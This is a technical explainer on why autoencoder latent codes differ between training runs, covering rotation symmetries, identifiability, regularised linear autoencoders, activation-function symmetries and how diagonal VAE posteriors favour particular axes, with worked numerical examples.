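# Why autoencoder latent codes differ between training runs, and what that means for interpreting their features

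## What is a latent code, and in what sense can two runs disagree about it?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the data from that list. It has two parts. The encoder f takes an input x, say an image, and returns a vector z = f(x), the latent code. Each entry of the vector is one coordinate. The decoder g takes the code and returns a reconstruction g(z) of the input. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower the reconstruction loss

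L = ||x − g(f(x))||²,

averaged over the training data. For an image, this is the squared error summed over all pixels. Nobody labels the data or prescribes what a coordinate should stand for. In a plain autoencoder the code usually has far fewer entries than the input, so the network cannot simply copy. People who inspect the code hope that the few remaining numbers correspond to something recognisable, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the thickness of its stroke.

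A run is one complete training of an autoencoder. It starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and a single number, the seed, determines these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed tend to end with similar losses but usually learn different codes.

In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder with a two-coordinate code several times from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Each code is a point in a plane, so they could plot the codes of the images. The distances between images are approximately the same in every plot, but the positions differ. The plots look like the same cloud of points, rotated or flipped between runs.

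The same thing happens when the code has many coordinates, but it is harder to see. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and plotting the points along the leading directions gives a flat picture of the cloud. Moschella and colleagues drew two rows of these pictures for a larger autoencoder. In the upper row, they fitted a separate PCA to each run, and the pictures looked alike. In the lower row, they fitted the PCA to the first run and applied it unchanged to the others, and the pictures looked different. Fitting a new PCA to each run cancels the rotation between runs, because the leading directions rotate with the cloud. Reusing the first run's PCA assumes that the third number, for example, means the same thing in both codes.

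Decoders take the same thing for granted. With codes of 500 coordinates, the mean squared error on MNIST was 0.66 when encoder and decoder came from the same run. When Moschella and colleagues joined the encoder of one run to the decoder of another, it rose to 97.79. (Their remedy is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which cancels such rotations.)

The variational autoencoder (VAE), one of two variants of the plain autoencoder that appear throughout this literature, encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian. The decoder works from a sample of that distribution. The loss has an extra term that penalises distributions far from a fixed one, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian centred on the origin. The prior keeps the codes of all runs in the same region of space, but it does not make them interchangeable.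 In the joining test, the MNIST error of the VAEs rose from 1.31 to 98.51. The mismatched VAE decoders still produced meaningful images, but the images did not match the inputs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a wide code, often with more entries than the input, and a penalty or hard limit keeps all but a few entries at zero for any one input. Researchers usually train SAEs on the internal activations of another network, such as a language model, to find out what that network represents. Each unit, called a latent, has an encoder row that determines when it is active, a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and an activation on each input. A feature is the property that people take a coordinate or latent to represent.

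### A label is a claim about an axis

A basis is a set of directions, used as axes, that gives every point exactly one set of coordinates. Rotating the axes 45 degrees counterclockwise changes a point's coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71) without moving the point. Either set of axes describes the point equally well.

"Coordinate 3 means slant" is a statement about an axis, so its truth depends on the basis. If it is true in run A, how much we can infer from it about run B depends on how the two codes differ.

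A change in the order and sign of the coordinates affects interpretation least. For example, run B may have the same coordinates as run A, except that slant is in coordinate 7 and is measured leftward instead of rightward. The label still applies once somebody finds the coordinate's new position. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out that no training method can reasonably be expected to remove these differences, because nothing determines which factor should come first, or whether horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. A change of scale, like one from inches to centimetres, is about as harmless. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the exact symmetries of an SAE are similarly mild, consisting of permutations and positive rescalings of its latents.

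A rotation mixes coordinates. Say that run A has slant in coordinate 3 and stroke thickness in coordinate 5, and that the code of run B is the same cloud turned by 45 degrees in the plane of those two:

z′₃ = 0.71 (z₃ + z₅), z′₅ = 0.71 (z₅ − z₃).

In run B, coordinate 3 is high for digits that lean or have a thick stroke, and highest for digits with both. The label "slant" no longer fits coordinate 3 or any other single coordinate, but slant can still be recovered as 0.71 (z′₃ − z′₅). Distances and angles between codes are also unchanged, so an image keeps its nearest neighbours. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that a linear predictor with access to the whole code does exactly as well after a rotation, although individual coordinates may lose their predictive power. The reconstruction can also be identical, because the decoder can undo the rotation.

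An invertible linear map can also stretch the code and shear it, and then distances and angles go as well. Slant is still a weighted sum of coordinates, but no single coordinate need carry it. Even where one does, the label can come apart in a way that is easy to miss. Take the shear

z′₃ = z₃, z′₅ = z₅ + z₃.

Coordinate 3 measures slant in both runs, and its values would agree perfectly across images. But raising coordinate 3 by one unit in run B while holding coordinate 5 fixed makes the digit lean further and also thins its stroke, because z₅ = z′₅ − z′₃. So coordinate 3 still measures slant in run B's encoder, but changing it in the decoder no longer affects slant alone.

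*From Core to Detail* (2026) found a split of this kind in trained models, including FactorVAEs, which are VAEs with an added penalty on statistical dependence between coordinates. About six of the FactorVAEs' leading coordinates had a squared correlation of at least 0.95 across seeds on 10,000 held-out images. But when the paper compared the paths through image space produced by changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed, agreement for the six best-matched coordinates was only 0.70 to 0.89.

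An invertible nonlinear map guarantees only that different codes stay different. A coordinate can keep its label under some of these maps. If run B encodes the cube of slant where run A encodes slant, a higher value still means more slant, although the correlation between the runs drops. Under other maps, no fixed label is accurate. For example, a map could rotate every code about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Coordinate 3 might then follow slant near the centre, thickness further out, and slant with the sign reversed further out still. No single weighted sum of coordinates would recover slant everywhere, even though a flexible enough decoder could still reconstruct every digit.

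This last case is a problem for anyone who wants to infer dynamics from a code. *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026), which is about finding equations of motion in compressed descriptions of physical systems, notes that autoencoders trained from different initialisations may reconstruct a field about equally well while their codes trace paths of different shape over time. PCA coordinates are much more constrained, because the covariance of the data determines them up to sign and up to rotations among directions of equal variance.

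### How far apart are actual runs?

Two runs can differ by more than the approximate rotation or reflection suggested by the MNIST plots. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared plain and variational autoencoders, each trained from five seeds, on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. Its results challenge the assumption that angle-preserving maps account for most of the similarity between seeds.

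Nelson and colleagues could control how close the relation between two codes was to a rigid map, meaning any combination of rotation, reflection and translation. They trained pairs of autoencoders on MNIST from different seeds, again with two coordinates, and varied a setting of the activation function that limits how strongly the decoder can stretch or squeeze distances. For each pair, they found the best rigid map from one code to the other and measured the remaining error. The error shrank towards zero as the decoders came closer to preserving distances, which they did most fully when the network was linear. These same decoders rebuilt the digits less well, so close agreement between codes doesn't imply good reconstruction.

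The same paper also measures how much of the difference each class of map removes in larger networks, not all of them autoencoders. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the remaining error, as a fraction of the diameter of the latent space, was 0.382 after the best reordering with sign flips, 0.206 after the best rigid map with a common rescaling, and 0.175 after the best linear map. Rotation thus accounts for much more of the disagreement than stretching and shearing do, and rotation alone is enough to invalidate labels on single coordinates. A wider class of maps always fits at least as well as a narrower class it contains, so a claim that two runs agree is incomplete unless it specifies the class of maps.

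### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable when different values of it always imply different distributions of the data, so enough data would determine its value. For learned representations, the word has been used for two different properties, which Nelson and colleagues separate. Both of their definitions start with a class H of permitted transformations, such as signed reorderings or rigid maps, and all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss.

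Statistical identifiability up to H requires that independent solutions give the same code, apart from a transformation in H. For any two minimising encoders f and f′ there must be some h in H with

||f − h∘f′|| ≤ ε,

where h∘f′ means encoding with f′ and then applying h, and the bars stand for the largest distance over inputs (ignoring sets of inputs that have probability zero). With ε = 0 the match is exact. A positive ε leaves some slack, and the authors then speak of near-identifiability.

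Structural identifiability brings in the factors u(x) that actually generated the input, for instance the slant and thickness settings of a program that drew the digit. Every minimising encoder must now satisfy

||h∘f − u|| ≤ ε

for some h in H. The comparison is no longer between runs but between each run and the process behind the data.

Both definitions concern perfect minimisers of the expected loss, but real runs use finite data and stop short of the minimum. Experiments across seeds can therefore provide evidence about statistical identifiability but cannot establish it. Structural identifiability is even harder to test because u is known only for synthetic data.

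If a code is structurally identifiable up to rigid maps, it is also statistically identifiable up to rigid maps, because two codes that each lie within ε of the true factors lie within 2ε of each other. The converse fails, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with linear regression on a nonlinear process. Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and many analysts each fit a straight line by least squares. Given enough data, they all arrive at y = x − 1/6, even though the true relationship is quadratic.

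A latent code can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that images vary in two independent factors, slant s and thickness t, with equal variance. Each factor changes the pixels along its own direction, and the two directions are 45 degrees apart because slanting and thickening darken some of the same pixels. If a linear autoencoder uses the principal components as its axes, the first axis lies midway between the two directions and the second is perpendicular to it. The first coordinate is then proportional to s + t and the second to t − s.

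Every run returns this pair, apart from possible sign changes, so the code is statistically identifiable up to signed reorderings. It is not structurally identifiable up to signed reorderings, because no swap or sign flip turns s + t into s. It is structurally identifiable up to invertible linear maps, because suitable sums and differences of the two coordinates recover s and t. If someone found the same first coordinate in ten runs and labelled it "slant", the label would be wrong even though the coordinate is reproducible.

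## Why does reconstruction error leave the coordinates undetermined?

The reconstruction loss compares an autoencoder's input with its output. It doesn't depend directly on the code between them, so a change to the code leaves the loss the same if the decoder also changes to produce the same output. For a linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions, we can show how much freedom this leaves in one line of algebra.

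The encoder of a linear autoencoder is a matrix W₁ that turns an input x into a code z = W₁x with k coordinates. The decoder is a second matrix W₂, so the reconstruction is W₂W₁x. (Assume that the data are centred, so that each pixel averages zero.) Take any invertible k × k matrix G, and replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. Every code changes from z to Gz, but the reconstruction stays the same:

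(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

The equality holds for every possible input, including images outside the training set, so neither more data nor a better fit can help choose between the two codes.

### One image, two codes

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-coordinate code measures a digit's size and the second its slant, and one image has the code (3, 1). The decoder's first column, d₁, is the pattern of pixel changes for one unit of size, and its second column, d₂, is the pattern for one unit of slant. The reconstruction is 3d₁ + d₂.

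Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The code (3, 1) becomes (4/√2, −2/√2), or about (2.83, −1.41). The matching decoder has the columns

d′₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2, d′₂ = (d₂ − d₁)/√2,

and its reconstruction is

2.83 d′₁ − 1.41 d′₂ = 2(d₁ + d₂) − (d₂ − d₁) = 3d₁ + d₂.

This is the same image, pixel for pixel, but each new coordinate mixes size and slant, as the earlier rotation mixed slant and thickness. A smaller, more slanted digit with the old code (1, 3) has the new code (2.83, 1.41), so its new first coordinate matches the first image's.

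Transformations other than rotations can also leave the reconstruction unchanged. For example, the shear z′₁ = z₁ + z₂, z′₂ = z₂ turns the code (3, 1) into (4, 1), and a decoder with columns d₁ and d₂ − d₁ still returns 3d₁ + d₂. For a code with k coordinates, all k² entries of the matrix G are free as long as G is invertible, which gives 4 free numbers for two coordinates and 4,096 for 64.

### What training does determine

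The loss depends only on the product W₂W₁, so training can determine the product but not its two factors. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that the best product projects each input onto the principal subspace, the flat k-dimensional slice of the data space that contains the k leading principal directions. They also proved that, if the variances along the principal directions all differ, the loss has no other minimum. The other points where the gradient vanishes are saddles.

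The matrices themselves, in their words, are "never unique". If the columns of U are the leading principal directions, every optimal pair has the form

W₂ = UC, W₁ = C⁻¹Uᵀ,

where C can be any invertible matrix. The coordinates are the principal components only if C is the identity. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a C that looks random. In their view, this explained why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the work in those simulations seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

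Two successful runs of a linear autoencoder thus find the same subspace and produce the same reconstructions, but nothing in the reconstruction error makes them use the same axes within that subspace.

### Equal penalties leave a rotation

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, reported a way to recover the principal directions from the weights of a trained linear autoencoder. The argument above suggests that this shouldn't work. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, describe their surprise at the result and how they resolved it. Plaut's code trained the network with an L2 penalty, a common addition to the loss that discourages large weights:

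||X − W₂W₁X||² + λ(||W₁||² + ||W₂||²).

Here X holds all the inputs, ||W||² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Plaut's theorem was retracted after Kunin and colleagues got in touch.)

The penalty on the sum of squared weights rules out stretching. Suppose that a code has one coordinate and that the encoder and decoder weights must multiply to 1. The sum of squares is 2 for the pair (1, 1), 4.25 for (2, 0.5), and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). It is smallest when the two weights are equal. Kunin and colleagues proved more generally that the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero.

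Rotation is still permitted, because it doesn't change the length of a vector and so doesn't change the sum of squares. The penalty therefore reduces the permitted maps from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. The number of free parameters falls from k² to k(k − 1)/2, which is 1 for two coordinates (a single angle) and 2,016 for 64.

The principal directions can now be read from the decoder, whose optimal form is

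W₂ = U S Oᵀ.

O is an arbitrary rotation or reflection, and S is a diagonal matrix with the entries √(1 − λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the sum of squares of the data along principal direction i. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into three factors of this kind: perpendicular directions, a scaling of each direction, and a rotation. When the scalings all differ, the split is unique apart from signs, so the SVD of the decoder returns U whatever O happens to be. For example, with λ = 1 and sums of squares of 4 and 2, the scalings are 0.87 and 0.71. The penalty shrinks the weaker direction more, and this difference is what allows the SVD to tell the two apart. (Directions with σᵢ² below λ disappear from the code altogether.)

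Kunin and colleagues checked the result on MNIST by training linear autoencoders with nine coordinates under three losses. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions, up to sign, only when the loss penalized the encoder and decoder separately. They did not match when the loss had no penalty or penalized the product W₂W₁, because G cancels in that product just as it does in the reconstruction.

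Even when the SVD succeeds, it is an extra step after training. The trained code's coordinates are still an arbitrary rotation of the principal components, so a label on coordinate 3 is no more reliable than before.

### Fixing the axes, slowly

Training has to treat the coordinates differently to recover the principal components directly. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each coordinate its own penalty, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The direction with the most variance has the largest weights in the optimal solution, so the total penalty is lowest when that direction is on the coordinate with the smallest penalty. Rotating the code would mix coordinates with different penalties and raise the loss. Bao and colleagues proved that the coordinates at the minimum are unique up to sign flips, provided that the variances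 differ and the penalties are not too large.

Nested dropout creates the inequality in another way. At each training step, it draws a random cut-off b and sets all coordinates after the b-th to zero. Coordinate 1 often has to reconstruct the data alone, coordinates 1 and 2 often have to do it together, and so on, which favours putting the most important direction first. According to *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), the optimum is unique if the decoder columns must also be perpendicular and of unit length, and it consists of the principal directions in order of variance. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use a related loss that adds up the errors for every cut-off instead of drawing one at random. (A linear VAE can also find the principal components, though not their order, as *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective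 on Posterior Collapse* (2019) shows.)

These results describe the minimum, and training can take a very long time to reach it. Bao and colleagues plotted the loss for a two-coordinate code with unequal penalties and found a narrow, nearly circular valley. Gradient descent quickly reaches the valley floor, where the subspace is right and the reconstruction error is low. It then moves slowly around the circle toward the correct angle, because the floor hardly slopes.

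The condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature at the minimum to the flattest, measures how bad this is. The steepest direction limits the size of a stable step, and steps of that size make little progress in the flattest direction. For nested dropout with the random cut-off averaged out, Bao and colleagues derived a lower bound of

8σ₁²(k − 1)² / (σ₁² − σₖ²),

even when the cut-off probabilities are the best possible. The bound is always above 8(k − 1)², which is 8 for two coordinates, 2,888 for 20 and 31,752 for 64.

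Their experiments are consistent with this. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, they counted how many passes through the data each method needed to bring the decoder columns reasonably close to the principal directions. For large codes, neither unequal penalties nor nested dropout did this within 50,000 passes. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made both methods faster but did not solve the problem. Adding a small explicit rotation to each update did help, because it turns the code towards the principal axes without changing the reconstruction loss.

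On the training curve, the loss drops early and then looks flat, while the axes may still be far from their final position. Two runs that stop at the same loss can therefore have different coordinates, even when the objective has only one solution in theory.

### Directions with nearly equal variance

All of these results assume that the variances differ, because PCA cannot single out axes among directions of exactly equal variance. *σ-PCA* (2023) calls this "subspace rotational indeterminacy".

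Nearly equal variances cause a milder version of the problem. Let a and b be the variances along two perpendicular directions, and let c be a small covariance between them. The principal axes then lie at an angle θ to the two directions, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b).

With variances a = 2 and b = 1 and covariance c = 0.05, the axes turn by about 3 degrees. With a = 1.05 and the same b and c, they turn by about 32 degrees. The covariance is still tiny relative to the variances, but each axis is now a substantial mixture of the two directions. If b comes out slightly larger than a, the two components swap order.

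Linear autoencoders trained to the exact optimum on the same data would not differ in this way, because the data covariance is the same for every run. But real runs stop before reaching the optimum, and close variances slow down the alignment. In Bao and colleagues' explicit rotation method, the smallest gap between variances determines the speed of the final convergence. With nonlinear autoencoders, the covariance of the code also differs slightly between runs, so even a perfect PCA of each code can return swapped or mixed components.

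### Nonlinear autoencoders have more freedom

The argument about G carries over to nonlinear networks almost word for word. Let f be the encoder and g the decoder, and let h be any invertible map from codes to codes. Define a new encoder f′ = h∘f, which encodes with f and then applies h, and a new decoder g′ = g∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h. Then

g′(f′(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).

The loss is again identical, even though h can now be nonlinear. For example, h(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) sends the code (3, 1) to (3, 10). The new decoder squares the first coordinate and subtracts the result from the second. This recovers (3, 1), so the decoder produces the same digit.

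An invertible map h can change the code without changing the reconstruction only if the encoder can compute h∘f and the decoder can compute g∘h⁻¹. Linear maps often meet this condition because many autoencoders have a linear layer just before the code and another just after it. These two layers can absorb any invertible matrix G exactly, however many nonlinear layers surround them. A nonlinear h is harder because the other layers have to approximate it. Large networks can approximate many such maps, but small networks, or networks with a penalty on their weights, may be able to do so only with a higher loss.

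*PCAE* (2026) notes that unequal penalties and nested dropout recover PCA exactly in linear autoencoders but not in nonlinear ones, where the variance that the code misses does not lie along perpendicular directions in the input space.

When many solutions have the same loss, the initial weights can determine which one training reaches. The smallest possible autoencoder takes single numbers as data and has one encoder weight w₁ and one decoder weight w₂. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 reconstructs the data perfectly. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight changes in proportion to the other, with the same factor, so w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value throughout training. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends near (1.06, 0.94), and one that starts at (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Both have zero loss, but the second run's code is almost twice as large as the first's. An optimiser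 that scales the step for each weight separately, as Adam does, would generally reach different endpoints from the same initial weights.

In a linear autoencoder with more coordinates, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant in the same way. If the initial weights are tiny, this matrix starts close to zero and stays there. The encoder and decoder are then nearly balanced, as they would be under an equal L2 penalty, and two such runs differ by little more than a rotation or reflection. This may partly explain why the MNIST codes of Moschella and colleagues looked like rotated and reflected copies of each other. The same balance isn't guaranteed in deep nonlinear networks, which most people train with other optimisers and larger steps.

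### Activation functions that tie the code to its axes

Some architectures do single out the coordinate axes. For example, an encoder may pass each coordinate through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear layer before the ReLU can still rotate its output, but the layer after it may no longer be able to undo the rotation.

Two inputs whose values before the ReLU are (3, −1) and (3, −2) both have the code (3, 0) after it. Inserting the 45-degree rotation from above before the ReLU changes their codes to (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0). No invertible map applied after the ReLU can correct for the rotation, because it would have to turn these two different codes into the same one. For other inputs, it would have to restore differences that the ReLU has erased.

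Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps survive for several activation functions. A matrix A qualifies if some other matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

where σ applies the activation function to each coordinate. The next layer can then cancel B. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, only reorderings do. With ReLU, the permitted maps are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. The rescalings work because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) spells out, one can multiply the weights into a unit by a positive constant and divide the weights out of it by the same constant.

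Godfrey and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They transformed the output of one layer before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering with rescaling than after a random rotation. In a standard ResNet-50 classifier, rotating the axes also reduced the number of single units that responded to a recognisable concept, but it didn't in a version without the activation function at that point. So there is some justification for interpreting single coordinates after a ReLU that doesn't exist for a linear code.

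This calculation, however, covers only changes that adjacent layers can cancel exactly. Two runs can also reach solutions that no such change connects, since the deeper layers may have learned different functions. To see how common this is, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different seed, allowing only reordering and rescaling of the units in between. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent. A full linear map did significantly better, which means that the two networks did not simply have the same units in a different order.

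### How far do principal axes align real codes?

If two codes differed only by a rotation, and all their variances were well separated, we could easily make them comparable by rotating each code to its own principal axes, sorting the axes by variance, and correcting the signs. Li and Blair (2021), in *Eccentric Regularization*, tried something close to this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

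One study trained autoencoders with 64 coordinates, four runs per setting, then centred each run's codes and rotated them to their principal axes. It measured the angle between two runs' codes for the same test image, and averaged this angle over images and the six pairs of runs. The angle is 0 degrees if the codes point the same way and about 90 degrees if they are unrelated. For a plain autoencoder with only a very weak L2 penalty, the average was 48 degrees.

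Some of this could be due to swapped components and reversed signs. Li and Blair therefore used an assignment algorithm to find the reordering that best matched the components of the two runs, and flipped signs where necessary. The average angle fell to 38 degrees, still a cosine of only 0.79.

They repeated the measurement with regularisers that push the codes towards a more even distribution. The table gives some of the results. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the variances along the principal axes divided by their mean, so a low value means the variances are nearly equal. The eccentric autoencoder is Li and Blair's own method, in which codes repel one another while a pull towards the origin holds them together.

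| Model | Unevenness | Angle before matching | Angle after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.71 | 48° | 38° |
| VAE, weak regularisation | 0.71 | 51° | 40° |
| VAE, strong regularisation | 0.25 | 76° | 63° |
| Eccentric autoencoder, weak regularisation | 0.75 | 50° | 40° |
| Eccentric autoencoder, strong regularisation | 0.09 | 81° | 69° |

Runs agree less when the variances are more equal, as the argument about nearly equal variances predicts. The face images that Li and Blair generated from single components also fit this argument. Two runs of the eccentric autoencoder gave very similar sets of faces, but neighbouring components with close variances, such as the second and third, had partly mixed. The variances were almost identical in all four runs of each setting Li and Blair plotted, so runs can agree closely on how much the code varies along each principal axis but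 much less on the directions of those axes.

The experiment doesn't show what causes the remaining 38 degrees of disagreement. Reordering and sign flips cannot undo a rotation within a group of components with similar variances, and Li and Blair did not fit a general rotation. Some of the disagreement may come from such rotations, some from bending of the code, and some from information about the faces that one run encodes and another does not.

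### Factor analysts chose their axes by convention

Psychologists encountered the same ambiguity in factor analysis long before neural autoencoders existed. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam with many questions. Factor analysis summarises each student's answers with, say, two numbers, and the analyst hopes that one represents linguistic ability and the other logical ability. But rotating the two axes doesn't change how well the summary fits the answers. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, all rotations fit equally well, and many statisticians concluded that the individual axes could not mean anything.

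Practitioners went on rotating, and the most popular rule became varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. In the version that Rohe and Zeng study, it picks the rotation that maximises

Σⱼ [ mean(yⱼ⁴) − (mean(yⱼ²))² ],

where yⱼ is a student's score on axis j and the means run over all students. The bracket is the variance of the squared scores, which is large when a few scores on an axis are big and the rest are near zero. Two students with the scores (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a total of 40.5. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all four scores have the size 2.12 and the total is 0, so varimax prefers the first pair of axes.

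After the model is fitted, varimax picks axes that are easy to read. Whether those axes also match the true factors depends on the data. A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions looks the same from every angle, so the axes varimax picks for it reflect only chance variation in the sample. Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax does recover the true factors, up to order and sign, when they are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that any factor that is zero in more than five sixths of cases has such tails.

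## What must be added for the coordinates of a dense code to be determined?

Varimax can find meaningful axes only if the factors are not Gaussian. But a variational autoencoder usually assumes a standard Gaussian prior, which does not change under rotation.

### A Gaussian prior permits every rotation

The density of a standard Gaussian at a code z with k coordinates is

p(z) = (2π)^(−k/2) exp(−||z||²/2).

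The prior's density at z depends only on the length of z, which a rotation doesn't change. The code (3, 1) from the earlier example and its rotated version (2.83, −1.41) both have squared length 10, so they have the same density under the prior.

To get the probability of an image x, the model adds up the contributions of all codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, where p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder produces x from z. Now take any rotation U and a new decoder that first undoes it, so that p′(x|z) = p(x|Uᵀz). Substitute w = Uᵀz. A rotation preserves volume, so dz = dw, and

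p′(x) = ∫ p(x|Uᵀz) p(z) dz = ∫ p(x|w) p(Uw) dw = ∫ p(x|w) p(w) dw = p(x).

Every image has the same probability under both models, however nonlinear the decoder is. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot choose the axes.

In practice, VAEs maximise a lower bound on log p(x), the ELBO. This is a reconstruction term minus the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image (the posterior) is from the prior. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) showed in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating the codes doesn't change the ELBO either, as long as the posteriors rotate with them.

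The prior removes some of the freedom. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) derives that if the posteriors can be Gaussians of any shape, the codes at the optimum have zero mean, unit variance in every coordinate, and no correlation between coordinates. These statistics are taken over all images and include the encoder's noise. Stretching or shearing the code would violate these conditions, but rotating it would not. An equal L2 penalty had the same effect on linear autoencoders.

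### Noise that has axes

Most VAEs, however, restrict the posterior's shape. For each image, the encoder returns a mean μⱼ and a noise variance σⱼ² for every coordinate, and the noise is independent across coordinates. In two dimensions, the noise forms an ellipse aligned with the axes. This is called a diagonal posterior because the covariance matrix of the noise has zeros off the diagonal. If the ideal ellipse is tilted, the encoder can only approximate it, so rotating the code can change the loss.

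For a diagonal posterior, the KL divergence is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The term −log σⱼ² increases the loss as the noise in coordinate j shrinks. The total loss is therefore lower when the noise is small in the coordinates where it would most damage the reconstruction and larger elsewhere.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixels, (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Noise with standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ causes an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. If the KL term fixes σₓσᵧ at 1, the error is smallest when x gets little noise and y gets much, and that minimum is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5.

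Rotating the code by 45 degrees and having the decoder undo the rotation leaves the noise-free reconstructions unchanged. But the two multipliers become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error from noise rises to 2√(30.5 · 22.5) = 52.4, more than twice its value before the rotation. The error rises because both coordinates now matter about equally, so the noise can't be put in an unimportant one.

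The lowest error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns. Rotating the code changes the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they form. The product of the two lengths is never smaller than this area and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular, so the best rotation makes them perpendicular. The columns of the original three-pixel decoder are already nearly perpendicular, and rotating the code about 5 degrees further would lower the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

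For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies to the Jacobian, its linear approximation around each code. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the noise part of the loss is lowest when the columns of every Jacobian are perpendicular. In the linear case, this gives the principal directions if their strengths differ. The proof holds the noise-free reconstruction fixed and assumes that each coordinate either carries information with little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. In their experiments, a loss simplified using this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true KL term for at least 90 per cent of training.

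They then measured how far trained decoders were from having perpendicular columns, where 0 means perfect alignment. On dSprites, a set of small images of simple shapes, a β-VAE (a VAE that multiplies the KL term by a constant β) with a diagonal posterior scored 0.76. The same model with unrestricted posteriors scored 1.73, close to the 1.62 of a plain autoencoder and the 1.86 of a random decoder. This is good evidence that the diagonal posterior causes the alignment, because the two β-VAEs differ only in their posteriors. The effect was much smaller on MNIST, where a VAE scored 1.59, a plain autoencoder 1.83 and a random decoder 2.11.

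### What does a tilted code cost?

How strongly a diagonal posterior holds a code to its axes depends on how much the loss rises when the code turns. Kalinin gives a formula for a decoder that is approximately linear near a code. Let J be its Jacobian, let τ be the scale of the noise that the model assumes in the pixels, and let P = I + JᵀJ/τ². Compared with an unrestricted posterior, a diagonal one raises the loss by

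Δ = ½ (Σₐ ln Pₐₐ − ln det P),

where Pₐₐ are the diagonal entries of P. The difference is zero when P is diagonal and positive otherwise. For the three-pixel decoder with τ = 1, it is 0.04 in the original position and 0.69 after the rotation by 45 degrees.

Kalinin's main calculations use a simplified model of data with distinct classes, in which a single prototype image stands for each class. With two classes, the codes form two clusters separated by a narrow zone, which he calls a wall. The decoder's output changes quickly from one prototype to the other across this wall. The loss is lowest when the wall is perpendicular to one of the axes, so that a single coordinate separates the classes.

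The extra loss for a wall at 45 degrees depends on a ratio R, the squared distance between the prototypes divided by 8βσ². Here σ² is the assumed pixel variance. When R is 0.5 or less, the prior merges the two classes completely. Just above 0.5, the extra loss is only 0.001. It is 0.281 at R = 10 and approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, for very distinct classes.

For very distinct classes, the extra loss at any angle is −ln maxₐ|nₐ|, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the wall. In two dimensions, a tilt of 10 degrees adds only 0.015. The diagonal posterior thus penalises a strongly rotated code, but small tilts barely change the loss, so runs that stop at nearly the same loss could still differ by several degrees. In d dimensions, the worst tilt adds ½ ln d, which is 2.08 for 64 coordinates.

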